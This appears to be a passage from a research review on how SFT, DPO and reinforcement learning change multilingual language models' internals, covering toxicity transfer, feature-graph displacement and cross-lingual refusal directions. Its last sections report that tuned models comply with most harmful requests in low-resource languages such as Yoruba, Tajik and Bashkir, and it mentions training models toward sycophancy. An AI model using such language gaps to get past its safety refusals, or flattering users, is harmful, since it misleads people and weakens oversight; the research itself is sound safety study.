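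Despite the higher counts, the models did not develop separate networks for each language. Gain and colleagues listed how often each neuron in a layer was active, then computed the cosine between the lists from different fine-tuned models. In the middle and upper layers, it was usually above 0.98. Unrelated lists would also have a fairly high cosine because activity rates can't be negative, but it would be only about 0.75 if the rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

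The models differed much more in their last layer. Gain and colleagues ran the same text through differently trained models and compared the hidden states with CKA. At layer 36, the last, models trained to write different Indian languages had a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 for the English source text, but only 0.10 to 0.25 for the text in the target language. When all the models wrote English, the similarity for the target text was 0.78 to 0.89.

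Replacing layers provides causal evidence that the last layers matter. Gain and colleagues merged the parameters of the four models that translate from English into a single model. The merged model translated badly, with an average score of 23.7 on CHRF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a reference. Replacing its last five layers with those from the model trained for the requested language raised the score to 36.4. Replacing five randomly chosen earlier layers in the same way raised it only to 25.0.

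Wilie and colleagues found that the damage started in the early layers, whereas in Gain and colleagues' models, the CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions was about 0.99 over the first 12 layers. Both findings may hold, because CKA and the overlap score measure different changes. If training shifted every Hindi sentence by the same amount, CKA would stay at 1, but the shift could move Hindi away from the other languages and lower its overlap score. Early layers may therefore keep the arrangement of sentences within each language while the languages move apart. Computing both scores on the same fine-tuned models would show whether this happened.

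### Using several languages in the training data

One way to avoid separation is to train on several languages together. Gain and colleagues did this with their translation data, and the benefit depended on how well the original model already handled the languages. For translation from English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, one jointly trained model had an average CHRF score of 52.8, the same as four separately trained models. For the four Indian languages, the joint model averaged 39.3, compared with 51.6 for the separate models. That was still far above the original model's 22.9, and each separate model could write only in its own language.

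Park and colleagues compared several ways of combining languages while keeping the tasks the same. They made each task by removing a passage's key phrase and asking the model to pick it from nine options. They trained the model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model if it is correct. This method is related to preference tuning but uses no human preferences or reward model.

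The versions of the training data presented these tasks in English, in a target language, or in both languages in separate examples. Another version added code-switched examples, which mix the two languages within one task. Some had the passage in one language and the options in the other, while others switched languages within the passage. All versions also included the same general reasoning problems. The table gives the average accuracy of SmolLM3-3B, in per cent, on three translated cybersecurity benchmarks.

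| Cybersecurity tasks in training | Korean | Hindi | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 51.3 | 59.2 | 40.6 |
| English | 54.6 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| Target language | 58.5 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 42.0 |
| Both, in separate examples | 55.8 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 41.3 |
| Both, with code-switched examples | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 42.8 |

English tasks alone produced most of the gain in Hindi but almost none in Swahili. Adding separate examples in the target language did no better than using the target language alone, and in Korean it did worse. Code-switched examples gave the best average in all four languages. In Korean, the standard deviations across three random seeds were at most 0.5 points, so the differences there are much larger than the variation between runs. The gaps of about a point in Japanese and Swahili are less certain.

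Park and colleagues also measured the mean-centred cosine similarity between the model's representations of the English and Korean versions of 500 questions, at the marker that opens the model's reasoning. They report the results as curves without numerical values. Similarity rose in the middle layers in every version of the model. Across layers 12 to 24, it was highest after training on code-switched data and lower after training on English, on Korean, or on both in separate examples. Average neuron-wise correlation gave the same result. Training on both languages was therefore not enough to produce the highest similarity, at least in these single comparisons.

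Code-switched training appears to have increased similarity beyond what accuracy alone would explain, whereas better answers could explain the higher similarity in Gao and colleagues' comparison. The questions came from CyberMetric, a benchmark on which Korean-only and code-switched training gave almost the same accuracy (80.2 and 80.0 per cent in Korean, and 85.6 per cent each in English). The extra similarity therefore did not improve accuracy on that benchmark.

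Across all three benchmarks, code-switched training made the model's answers more consistent. The model correctly answered in Korean 56 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly in English, compared with 49 per cent after training on both languages separately, 48 per cent after English-only training and 35 per cent for the original model.

Cross-lingual instruction tuning may have a similar effect. Philippy and colleagues reported that the last-layer hidden states of Luxembourgish text became more similar to those of English, French and German text after this tuning. However, this may partly reflect a change in output language.

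### When only the output language changes

Fine-tuning can change the language a model writes without changing much about how it represents what it reads. Gain and colleagues' translation model trained on Hindi wrote almost entirely in Hindi, even when asked to translate English into Bengali. Its CHRF score on that task was 0.6, compared with 23.5 for the original model. A poor Bengali translation would normally score much higher, but Hindi shares almost no characters with Bengali.

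The European models fit the same explanation. The model trained on German scored 21 when asked for French, which shares an alphabet with German, and less than 1 when asked for Arabic or Ukrainian. These models apparently wrote in their training language regardless of the instruction. The high CKA between models trained on different target languages suggests that they still represented the English source text similarly.

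Reinforcement learning could cause a subtler drift towards English in the reasoning a model writes before answering. Park and colleagues cite findings by Tam and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues that models often reason more accurately in a dominant language than when forced to use another. Rewarding correct answers would then indirectly favour the dominant language.

Suppose a model attempts a Korean question 16 times, reasoning in English eight times and in Korean eight times. Five of the English attempts and three of the Korean ones reach the right answer. The algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average, which gives every correct attempt a weight of +1 and every incorrect one a weight of −1. The English attempts therefore have a total weight of +2 and the Korean ones −2. If the attempts are of similar length, the update makes the model more likely to reason in English.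 Park and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective would oppose any such drift.

Such a drift would affect some similarity scores more than others. If every Korean question began to trigger English reasoning, the hidden states at the opening marker might all shift towards those of the English questions. That would raise the raw cosine between translations and could make the languages appear to converge. The mean-centred cosine would not change if the shift were the same for every question, so Park and colleagues' similarity result is unlikely to come only from a uniform switch to English reasoning.

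The comparison of the written reasoning is more exposed to this problem. A judge model, GPT-5.5, read each system's reasoning for the English and Korean versions of each cybersecurity question and chose the system whose reasoning was more consistent between the two. It preferred the code-switched system in 59 per cent of cases and the Korean-only system in 22 per cent. Because the judge was told to ignore language-specific phrasing, a model that reasoned in English on both versions could have looked more consistent than one that used Korean for the Korean question. Reporting the language of each reasoning text, then repeating the comparison with every model required to reason in Korean, would separate the two effects.

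## What preference optimisation changes on its own

Most released tuned models have had both SFT and preference tuning, so comparing one with its base model shows only the combined effect. To separate the two, researchers have trained copies of the same base model with each method alone. In these experiments, SFT generally changed the models' internal features more than preference tuning or reinforcement learning did. Preference tuning could still change behaviour a great deal. In one study, DPO on English text alone made models less toxic in 17 languages.

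### Measuring a change against reruns

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, so a before-and-after difference may be partly chance. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by training Qwen3-1.7B several times with each recipe, using a different random seed each time. They then tested whether the tuned models lay further from the base model than from one another.

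Their measure relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each hidden state with a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and some correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as numbers or markup. The dictionary had 32,768 features for each layer, with 50 active at a time. Chen and colleagues applied the same dictionary, trained on the base model, to all the tuned models, so that feature 500 was the same direction in each.

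They ran 500 passages of general text through a model and recorded which features were active at the last token, at layers 14 and 22. For feature $i$ at layer 14 and feature $j$ at layer 22, the strength of the link is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{x}a_i(x)\,b_j(x)$$

where $a_i(x)$ and $b_j(x)$ are the two features' activations on passage $x$. (Only the 2,000 largest products for each passage count.) The 10,000 strongest links form the model's feature graph. If $E$ and $E'$ are the sets of links for two models, the displacement between them is

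$$D=1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}$$

Displacement is 0 if the two graphs have the same links and 1 if they have none in common. Replacing 300 of the 10,000 links gives a displacement of $600/10{,}300\approx 0.058$.

The rerun band is the range of displacements between pairs of reruns. A tuned model falls outside the band if its displacement from the base model is larger than that between any two reruns.

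| Training | Between reruns | From base to tuned model | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
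| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each of a model's attempts at a question with the group average. The first SFT row includes four reruns and one earlier run that is not part of the band.

After 29 steps, SFT had replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links, whereas two SFT runs differed from each other by about 180. DPO had replaced 160 to 180 links, about as many as differed between two DPO runs. Researchers who trained one DPO model and compared it with the base would have found a displacement of more than 3 per cent and could easily have attributed it to preference tuning.

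More training did not move the DPO models steadily further out of the band. An earlier version of the analysis had suggested that it did, with none of the four runs outside the band at 12 steps, two at 29 and all four at 60. But Chen and colleagues had built the base model's graph on a different kind of GPU from the tuned models' graphs. When they rebuilt all the graphs on one kind, the pattern disappeared, and they withdrew the claim.

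### What four reruns can establish

The SFT models lay far outside their band, about 18 standard deviations from the average distance between reruns. But under the assumption that Chen and colleagues make, four reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/5, however far outside the band the models lie.

Suppose SFT had no effect beyond the variation between runs, so that the base model was just like a fifth run. A model is the odd one out if it is further from every other model than those models are from one another. At most one of the five models can be the odd one out. If A and B both were, then for any third model C, A would have to be further from C than B is, and B further from C than A is. Each model has the same chance of being the odd one out, so the chance that it is the base model is at most 1/5. A larger gap does not lower this limit, and the six distances between the four reruns are not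 six independent observations, because each run appears in three of them.

With $k$ runs, the limit is $1/(k+1)$, so more reruns lower it. Chen and colleagues later increased the number of SFT runs to 20. All 20 lay outside the band, which gives $p\le 1/21$, or just under 0.05.

This calculation's assumption is not quite realistic, because every run starts from the base model. If the runs moved away from it in unrelated directions, they would tend to end up further from one another than from the base model. A real change common to all the runs could then leave them inside the band. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a result inside the band as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that none occurred.

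Comparing SFT with DPO directly avoids this problem. Each of the four SFT runs had a larger displacement than any of the four DPO runs. Only 2 of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four would separate them this completely, so the chance of complete separation is 1 in 35 if the recipes make no difference. Chen and colleagues calculated this figure after seeing the results, though the gap between the groups was also about five times the spread within either group.

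### Light training and an insensitive measure

The two recipes had different objectives, but DPO also used a learning rate ten times lower than SFT. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough estimate of how far parameters can move, and by that measure even 60 steps of DPO amounted to only a fifth of the SFT run. This SFT recipe changed the graph more than this DPO recipe, but the learning rates may explain the difference as much as the methods do.

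The measure may also not detect changes as small as those made by DPO. When Chen and colleagues built the graph of the same checkpoint on two kinds of GPU, the graphs differed by 0.030 to 0.037. They attribute this to small rounding differences that reorder the links near the 10,000 cut-off. Any change to a model's parameters also changes its rounding, so a displacement of about 0.033 could be close to the smallest the method can show. That would explain why the DPO figures hardly changed between 12 and 60 steps.

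Results on other measures were similar for SFT but less consistent for DPO. All 20 SFT runs were outside their band on both linear CKA and the distance between hidden states at layer 22. Two of the four DPO runs were outside their band on hidden-state distance, and none were on linear CKA.

A small displacement does not necessarily mean a small effect. GRPO raised accuracy on function calling, the task used for training, from 53 per cent to about 89 per cent on 100 held-out questions. SFT raised it to 64 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance in a test of this size. Yet only the SFT models were outside their band. Chen and colleagues decline to conclude that GRPO changed behaviour without changing the model's internals, because they measured accuracy on function-calling prompts and displacement on general text. GRPO also moved the hidden states by an average of 25.5 units per token,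 compared with 41.9 for SFT, so the internals did change.

The SFT data were also narrow, consisting of 900 function-calling examples. Narrow data can leave a bias that shows up even on unrelated text, and a broad set of instructions might have a different effect. The experiment also did not compare languages, and a displacement on general text does not show whether Hindi and English moved together, moved apart or shifted by the same amount.

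DPO can have a much larger effect at the scale of a released model. Chen and colleagues also examined the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B and goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. SFT moved the feature graph by 0.33, DPO by a further 0.20, and reinforcement learning by between 0.04 and 0.09 more. DPO changed all the parameters and used about 271,000 preference pairs, compared with 398 in the small experiment. These figures have no rerun band because there is only one checkpoint per stage. Still, given the 0.20 shift, it is unsafe to assume that preference tuning always leaves a model's features nearly unchanged.

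### Does preference tuning keep the base model's features?

Two other studies from 2026 also found that SFT changes more than preference optimisation does. Their agreement is more convincing because they used different measures, although comparing them helps reveal a weakness in each.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours. One was repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and the other was sycophancy, in which it agrees with a user's opinion whatever the facts. For each behaviour, they identified the neurons whose activity best predicted it, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then found the main directions along which those neurons' activity varied and compared these directions before and after training:

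$$S=\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_0^{\top}U_t\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U_0$ and $U_t$ are the $r$ main directions in the base and tuned models. The score is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular. It averaged 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT rewrites the structure behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly changes how strongly the model uses the existing structure.

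But DPO also changed the models' behaviour much less than SFT did. On the first of two measures of sycophancy, the SFT model scored 0.886 after training to increase it and 0.442 after training to reduce it. The DPO models scored 0.370 and 0.342 respectively. Opposite training goals made little difference to their behaviour, so it is not surprising that their internal directions stayed close to the base model's. The same problem appeared with repetition.

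DPO had a stronger effect when it followed SFT. For repetition, the models trained in opposite directions scored 0.967 and 0.596, and their overlap with the base model fell to about 0.60, below the 0.69 to 0.71 reached with SFT alone. Large changes in behaviour came with large changes in geometry in this experiment, so it is not evidence that DPO can produce the same behaviour as SFT with less internal change. The combined result is more relevant to released chat models, which usually go through SFT first.

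In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning had a smaller internal effect than SFT but was at least as successful. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths problems, separately with each method. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 40.0 per cent to 69.2 with SFT and 71.4 with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6 per cent to 30.1 after SFT but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning.

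To compare the models' features, they trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the hidden states of several models with one common set of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each model, and the relative length of those vectors shows which model it belongs to:

$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. A value near 1 means that almost only the tuned model uses it, and a value near 0 means that almost only the base model does. Most features were near 0.5 after both SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT also produced many above 0.8 and some close to 0, so it had added features and removed others. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme.

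Shi and colleagues also saved each model five times per epoch and listed the 50 features most specific to it at each checkpoint. The SFT lists settled early in training, whereas the reinforcement learning lists had almost nothing in common from one checkpoint to the next until near the end. This instability is a reason for caution, because the top 50 could change by chance if the features differ only slightly.

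They also found a small set of features, 50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model, that were more active after reinforcement learning on questions from several subjects. Artificially increasing their activity in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B made it correctly answer 56 per cent of the science questions that it had got wrong and the trained model had got right. Guessing on four-option questions would be right only about a quarter of the time. This suggests that the base model already had features that could support the new behaviour and that training made it use them more.

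Both the objective and the data in this experiment were unusual for preference tuning. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, and the model learned from its own attempts, while SFT trained it to imitate complete reasoning written by another model. The amount of unfamiliar text could therefore account for much of the difference between the two methods. DPO, like SFT, often trains on a fixed set of answers, so it may resemble this form of reinforcement learning less than the phrase "reward-based training" suggests.

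The ordering nonetheless appears in a third kind of measurement. Chen and colleagues cite work by Rojas Nunez and colleagues in which SFT disrupted the existing attention-head circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more than reinforcement learning did.

### What differs between the two answers

The DPO loss may be one reason why preference tuning would change a model less than SFT does. SFT raises the probability of everything in an example answer, including its language, format and style. DPO responds to the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one, so properties that both answers share largely cancel out. If both are in English, DPO puts little direct pressure on the model to write more English.

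Preferred and rejected answers can easily differ in ways nobody intended. In Chen and colleagues' first preference set, the preferred answers were correct function calls and the rejected ones were supposed to be incorrect calls, but all 900 rejected answers were long passages of reasoning with no usable call. DPO would have taught the model to change its format by no longer writing out its reasoning, instead of teaching it to choose the right function. Chen and colleagues noticed the error before training and rebuilt the data.

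A few directions in the weights may account for most of the effect of preference tuning. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, split the changes that DPO made to each weight matrix into the 16 strongest directions and the rest. Adding only the strongest directions to the base model reproduced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the rest left it close to the base. They did not compare this with SFT, so the pattern may not be specific to preference tuning. A model trained only in the strongest directions also did worse than one trained normally, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Still, if an important part of the change is confined to a few directions, its effect on other languages should depend on whether those directions serve the same function in each language.

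### English preference data and toxicity in 17 languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* examined this situation in 2024. At the time, the evidence on transfer was discouraging for some kinds of safety training. Models trained to refuse malicious requests often failed to do so in low-resource languages, and one study had found limited transfer even to Chinese. The researchers chose a different task, training models to continue a text without becoming toxic.

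The researchers trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. All the data was in English and concerned toxicity, so other kinds of preference data could not explain the result. They tested the models on about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Indonesian and Hindi. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic tool, Perspective API, scored their toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counted as toxic, averaged over the languages. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, so a higher value suggests less fluent writing.

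| Model | Toxic before DPO | Toxic after DPO | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 |

Toxicity fell by more than half in every model, including Llama2 and Llama3, whose pretraining text was mostly English. The mGPT figures are averages over five training runs, so they are unlikely to depend on one lucky random seed. The smaller reductions in the larger models may be due to the training method. The researchers updated all the parameters of the two smallest models, but for the others they trained only small added matrices with less than 2 per cent as many parameters as the model itself.

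The models did not lose their other abilities in the languages tested. In BLOOM 7.1B, scores on three question-answering benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese changed by less than one percentage point. But the perplexity of the continuations rose in all six models, and the larger models also wrote less varied text. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore have come with blander or less natural writing.

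The effect varied across languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The test included only languages that Perspective API could score, which excluded low-resource languages. Perspective API may also detect insults better in some of these languages than in others, and any insults it misses are left out of both the original toxicity score and the measured improvement.

### Toxic neurons that several languages share

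To explain the transfer, the researchers looked at individual neurons in mGPT. The study calls the vector that an active neuron adds to the hidden state its value vector. A second vector, the key vector, determines how active the neuron becomes: the larger its inner product with the hidden state, the stronger the activation. For neuron $j$, the contribution is

$$\sigma(k_j\cdot h)\,v_j$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $k_j$ the key vector, $v_j$ the value vector and $\sigma$ an activation function that gives a value near zero for strongly negative inputs.

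The search for toxic neurons used only English. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish toxic from non-toxic English comments, then selected the 100 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons whose value vectors pointed closest to the classifier's toxic direction. Of these 100, 36 were active on average when mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

These neurons were multilingual in two ways, which the study calls "dual multilinguality". Their value vectors raised the scores of related words in several languages. One vector, for example, promoted "propaganda", "corrupt" and "fraud" along with *пропаг*, the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda. The neurons' key vectors also responded to toxic prompts in many languages. A toxic Spanish prompt could therefore activate a neuron found with English data, which would make toxic Spanish words more likely.

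After DPO on English, the neurons' average activation fell in all the languages. This fits Lee and colleagues' earlier finding in English that DPO leaves a model able to produce toxic text but makes it avoid activating the neurons responsible.

Changing the neurons' activations directly also changed what the model wrote. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, without any training. When the researchers instead raised the activations of four neurons associated with sexual content, the model wrote obscene continuations of "I want to" in all four languages tested (English, Chinese, French and Spanish).

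This is strong evidence that a small group of neurons can influence toxicity in many languages, but weaker evidence that DPO works mainly through them, because training could also have changed many other components that mattered just as much. A more direct test would restore the 36 activations to their original level in the trained model and measure how much toxicity returned. The neuron experiments also covered only mGPT, a small model designed to be multilingual. Larger models trained mostly on English might distribute the same function differently.

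### Predicting which languages benefit

If English and another language activate the same neurons, DPO in English should affect that language more. The researchers could not observe this overlap without tuning the model, so they tested whether they could use translation retrieval instead. They measured retrieval accuracy on 200 translated toxic prompts at every layer of mGPT and averaged the results.

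Retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity. Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and German had the highest accuracy and the largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions and the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The study reports a similar relationship for Llama2 7B and BLOOM 7.1B.

A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between languages. With so few languages, the true value is uncertain, and a standard calculation that treats them as independent gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The European languages are related to one another, so there are even fewer independent cases. Pretraining could also affect both quantities separately. With more Spanish text, a model might match Spanish sentences to English ones more accurately and also use the same neurons for toxic content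 in both languages. If so, making the sentences more similar by some other means might not improve the transfer.

Other experiments show preference tuning carrying over between languages. For example, DPO on Chinese maths questions raised accuracy in Bengali and French. But a measure of similarity between languages that predicts less toxic writing may not predict other kinds of transfer. Lopo and colleagues found that similarity was only weakly linked to a model's ability to use examples in one language to solve tasks in another. They used cosine similarity instead of retrieval and did not study preference tuning, so their result does not contradict the one on toxicity.

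The 2024 study cites work showing that results depend on the task. English-dominated preference tuning worsened question answering in other languages, while reward models trained in English worked well for summaries. Toxic words may be an especially easy case, because a model can avoid them by suppressing a few neurons late in the process of choosing a word. Suppression alone cannot supply the knowledge and wording needed to answer a factual question in Hindi.

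### How behaviour can change while languages stay put

Preference tuning can change behaviour in many languages through shared neurons, without bringing the languages' hidden states closer together. Suppose a hidden state has length 100, a toxic neuron's key vector has length 3, and their inner product is 4, so the neuron is active. If training shifts the hidden state by 2 units directly against the key vector, the inner product falls by 6 to −2, which almost switches the neuron off. Yet the cosine between the old and new hidden states is 0.9998. Training could also change the key vector, and then the hidden state entering the layer would not have to move.

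If the same shift occurs in English and Hindi, the difference between their hidden states remains exactly the same:

$$(h_{\text{en}}+s)-(h_{\text{hi}}+s)=h_{\text{en}}-h_{\text{hi}}$$

A comparison of translations alone could therefore miss the change, even if both languages had become much less toxic.

Separate experiments support the inference that preference tuning can work with little movement between languages, but they do not show how often it does. The toxicity study did not measure how far hidden states moved in each language, and Chen and colleagues measured displacement without testing languages or toxicity. Wang and colleagues' DPO models stayed close to the base model, but their behaviour also changed little. The Tülu 3 checkpoints show that full-scale DPO can change a model's features considerably.

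The explanation also depends on pretraining having produced features that respond in both languages. English DPO can reduce a neuron's activity on toxic Hindi only if the neuron already responds to it.

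## Refusal directions compared across languages

Two studies used translations of the same requests to test whether harmful requests shift a model's hidden states in the same direction in every language. The shifts are nearly parallel across languages in which tuned models usually refuse such requests, but not in several low-resource languages. The hidden states for harmful and harmless requests are also generally closer together outside English.

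### A difference of two averages

To find a refusal direction, researchers subtract the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. At a chosen layer and token, the difference for language $\ell$ is

$$r_\ell=\frac{1}{|H_\ell|}\sum_{x\in H_\ell}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N_\ell|}\sum_{x\in N_\ell}h(x)$$

where $H_\ell$ is the set of harmful requests, $N_\ell$ the set of harmless ones and $h(x)$ the hidden state for request $x$. The difference counts as a refusal direction only if it governs whether the model refuses. Two languages' directions are parallel if the cosine between them is close to 1.

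The subtraction cancels the offset between languages, so parallel directions are compatible with languages that lie far apart.

They are also compatible with harmful and harmless requests that overlap, because an average does not show how widely the individual points spread. In this example, the first coordinate depends on the language and the second on harmfulness:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
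| Harmful requests | (3, 2), (3, 3), (3, 4) | (−3, 0), (−3, 1), (−3, 2) |
| Harmless requests | (3, −2), (3, −3), (3, −4) | (−3, 0), (−3, −1), (−3, −2) |
| Difference of averages | (0, 6) | (0, 2) |
| Silhouette by harmfulness | 0.77 | 0.22 |

The cosine between the two differences is exactly 1. In English, the sign of the second coordinate sorts every request correctly. In Hindi, one harmful and one harmless request share the point (−3, 0), so no rule based on the hidden state can sort every Hindi request correctly. The requests are equally spread out in both languages, but the Hindi shift is a third as long as the English one.

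### Nearly parallel directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to translate English requests into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. Every language has the same requests, so the dataset avoids the main weakness of Verma and Bharadwaj's comparison.

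They took the hidden states at the template markers that follow the user's message, which are the same in every language. They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Before sampling the harmful requests, they removed any for which the model gave less than half the probability to typical first words of a refusal, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German.

In the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions were approximately parallel across languages. Their similarity, shown in heat maps of cosines, peaked at around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. The paper also has two-dimensional plots with an arrow for each language, but according to a footnote, the arrows are illustrative and do not strictly connect the group averages.

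Parallel directions could have a simpler cause than a shared concept of harm. The harmful requests came from collections built to test safety, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The two groups probably also differ in topic and style, and translation would carry those differences into every language. Hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, would help to rule out this explanation.

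The refusal directions may also be similar across languages partly because the replies are similar, since the hidden states partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. Llama's typical refusals of Yoruba requests began with "I", which suggests that it refused in English.

### Weaker separation outside English

Wang and colleagues also measured how often the unaltered models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. An automatic classifier judged the answers after translation into English. For each of six languages, the table shows the compliance rate, then the silhouette score of harmful against harmless requests in that language.

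| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2%, 0.25 | 23.4%, 0.22 | 7.9%, 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in all three models. Its score is more than twice that of German in Llama but almost equal to it in Gemma.

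Yoruba does not fit the pattern. In Llama and Qwen, its silhouette score is higher than German's, yet the models comply with most harmful Yoruba requests and few German ones. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is not far from the harmless ones. A compact group can have a high silhouette score even when the gap is small, so the score alone cannot show whether weak separation explains unsafe answers.

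The Yoruba figures also depend on which requests remained after filtering. If Llama complied with about 83 per cent of the harmful requests, the filter may have left only an unusual minority for computing the direction. Translation quality is another possible problem. When Wang and colleagues translated the harmful requests back into English, Yoruba scored 72 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals, the lowest score they list, compared with 91 for Dutch. An error in translating into Yoruba or back into English could lower that score.

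### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so it was uncertain whether its behaviour was typical of such languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the analysis on the tuned Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The resource classes below run from 0 (fewest language-technology resources) to 5 (most).

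| Language | Resource class | Compliance | Silhouette | Direction compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 | Close |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 | Diverges |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 | Nearly perpendicular |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 | Nearly perpendicular |

Only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01 at layer 30, the layer used for the English direction. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree: it holds for languages in which the model usually refuses harmful requests and for Belarusian, where refusal is less reliable, but not for languages in which the model complies with most such requests. Interventions in both studies confirmed that refusal directions causally affect refusal, although the directions from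 Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to account for the Bashkir result. Suppose the squared distance between the true harmful and harmless averages is $g$ times the variance within each group. With $n$ requests in each group, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{g}{g+2/n}}$$

If the variance is spread over many dimensions, a silhouette of 0.046 corresponds to $g\approx0.2$. With 128 requests per group, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be about 0.96. It would be about 0.91 even if filtering had left only 30 harmful Bashkir requests. So if the true Bashkir and English directions were parallel, their measured cosine should be around 0.9 or higher.

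But comparing the languages only at layer 30 may miss similarity at other layers. Bashkir's refusal direction was most similar to English's at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova infers that both languages have a signal related to refusal, but at a different depth. The paper's text doesn't give the similarity values at those layers, so the directions there may be only somewhat more similar than at layer 30.

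Even well-separated groups can have silhouette scores near 0 in thousands of dimensions, so the low scores here don't prove that the groups overlap. Plotting the requests along the line connecting the two averages would show how much the groups overlap.

The ranking by silhouette score is clear at the top but less so at the bottom. Ivanova's 95 per cent intervals for English (0.345 to 0.377) and Belarusian (0.155 to 0.195) were well apart, but those for Tajik (0.061 to 0.082) and Bashkir (0.045 to 0.061) just met. All these intervals are slightly too high, because resampling repeats some requests and the distance between identical requests is zero.

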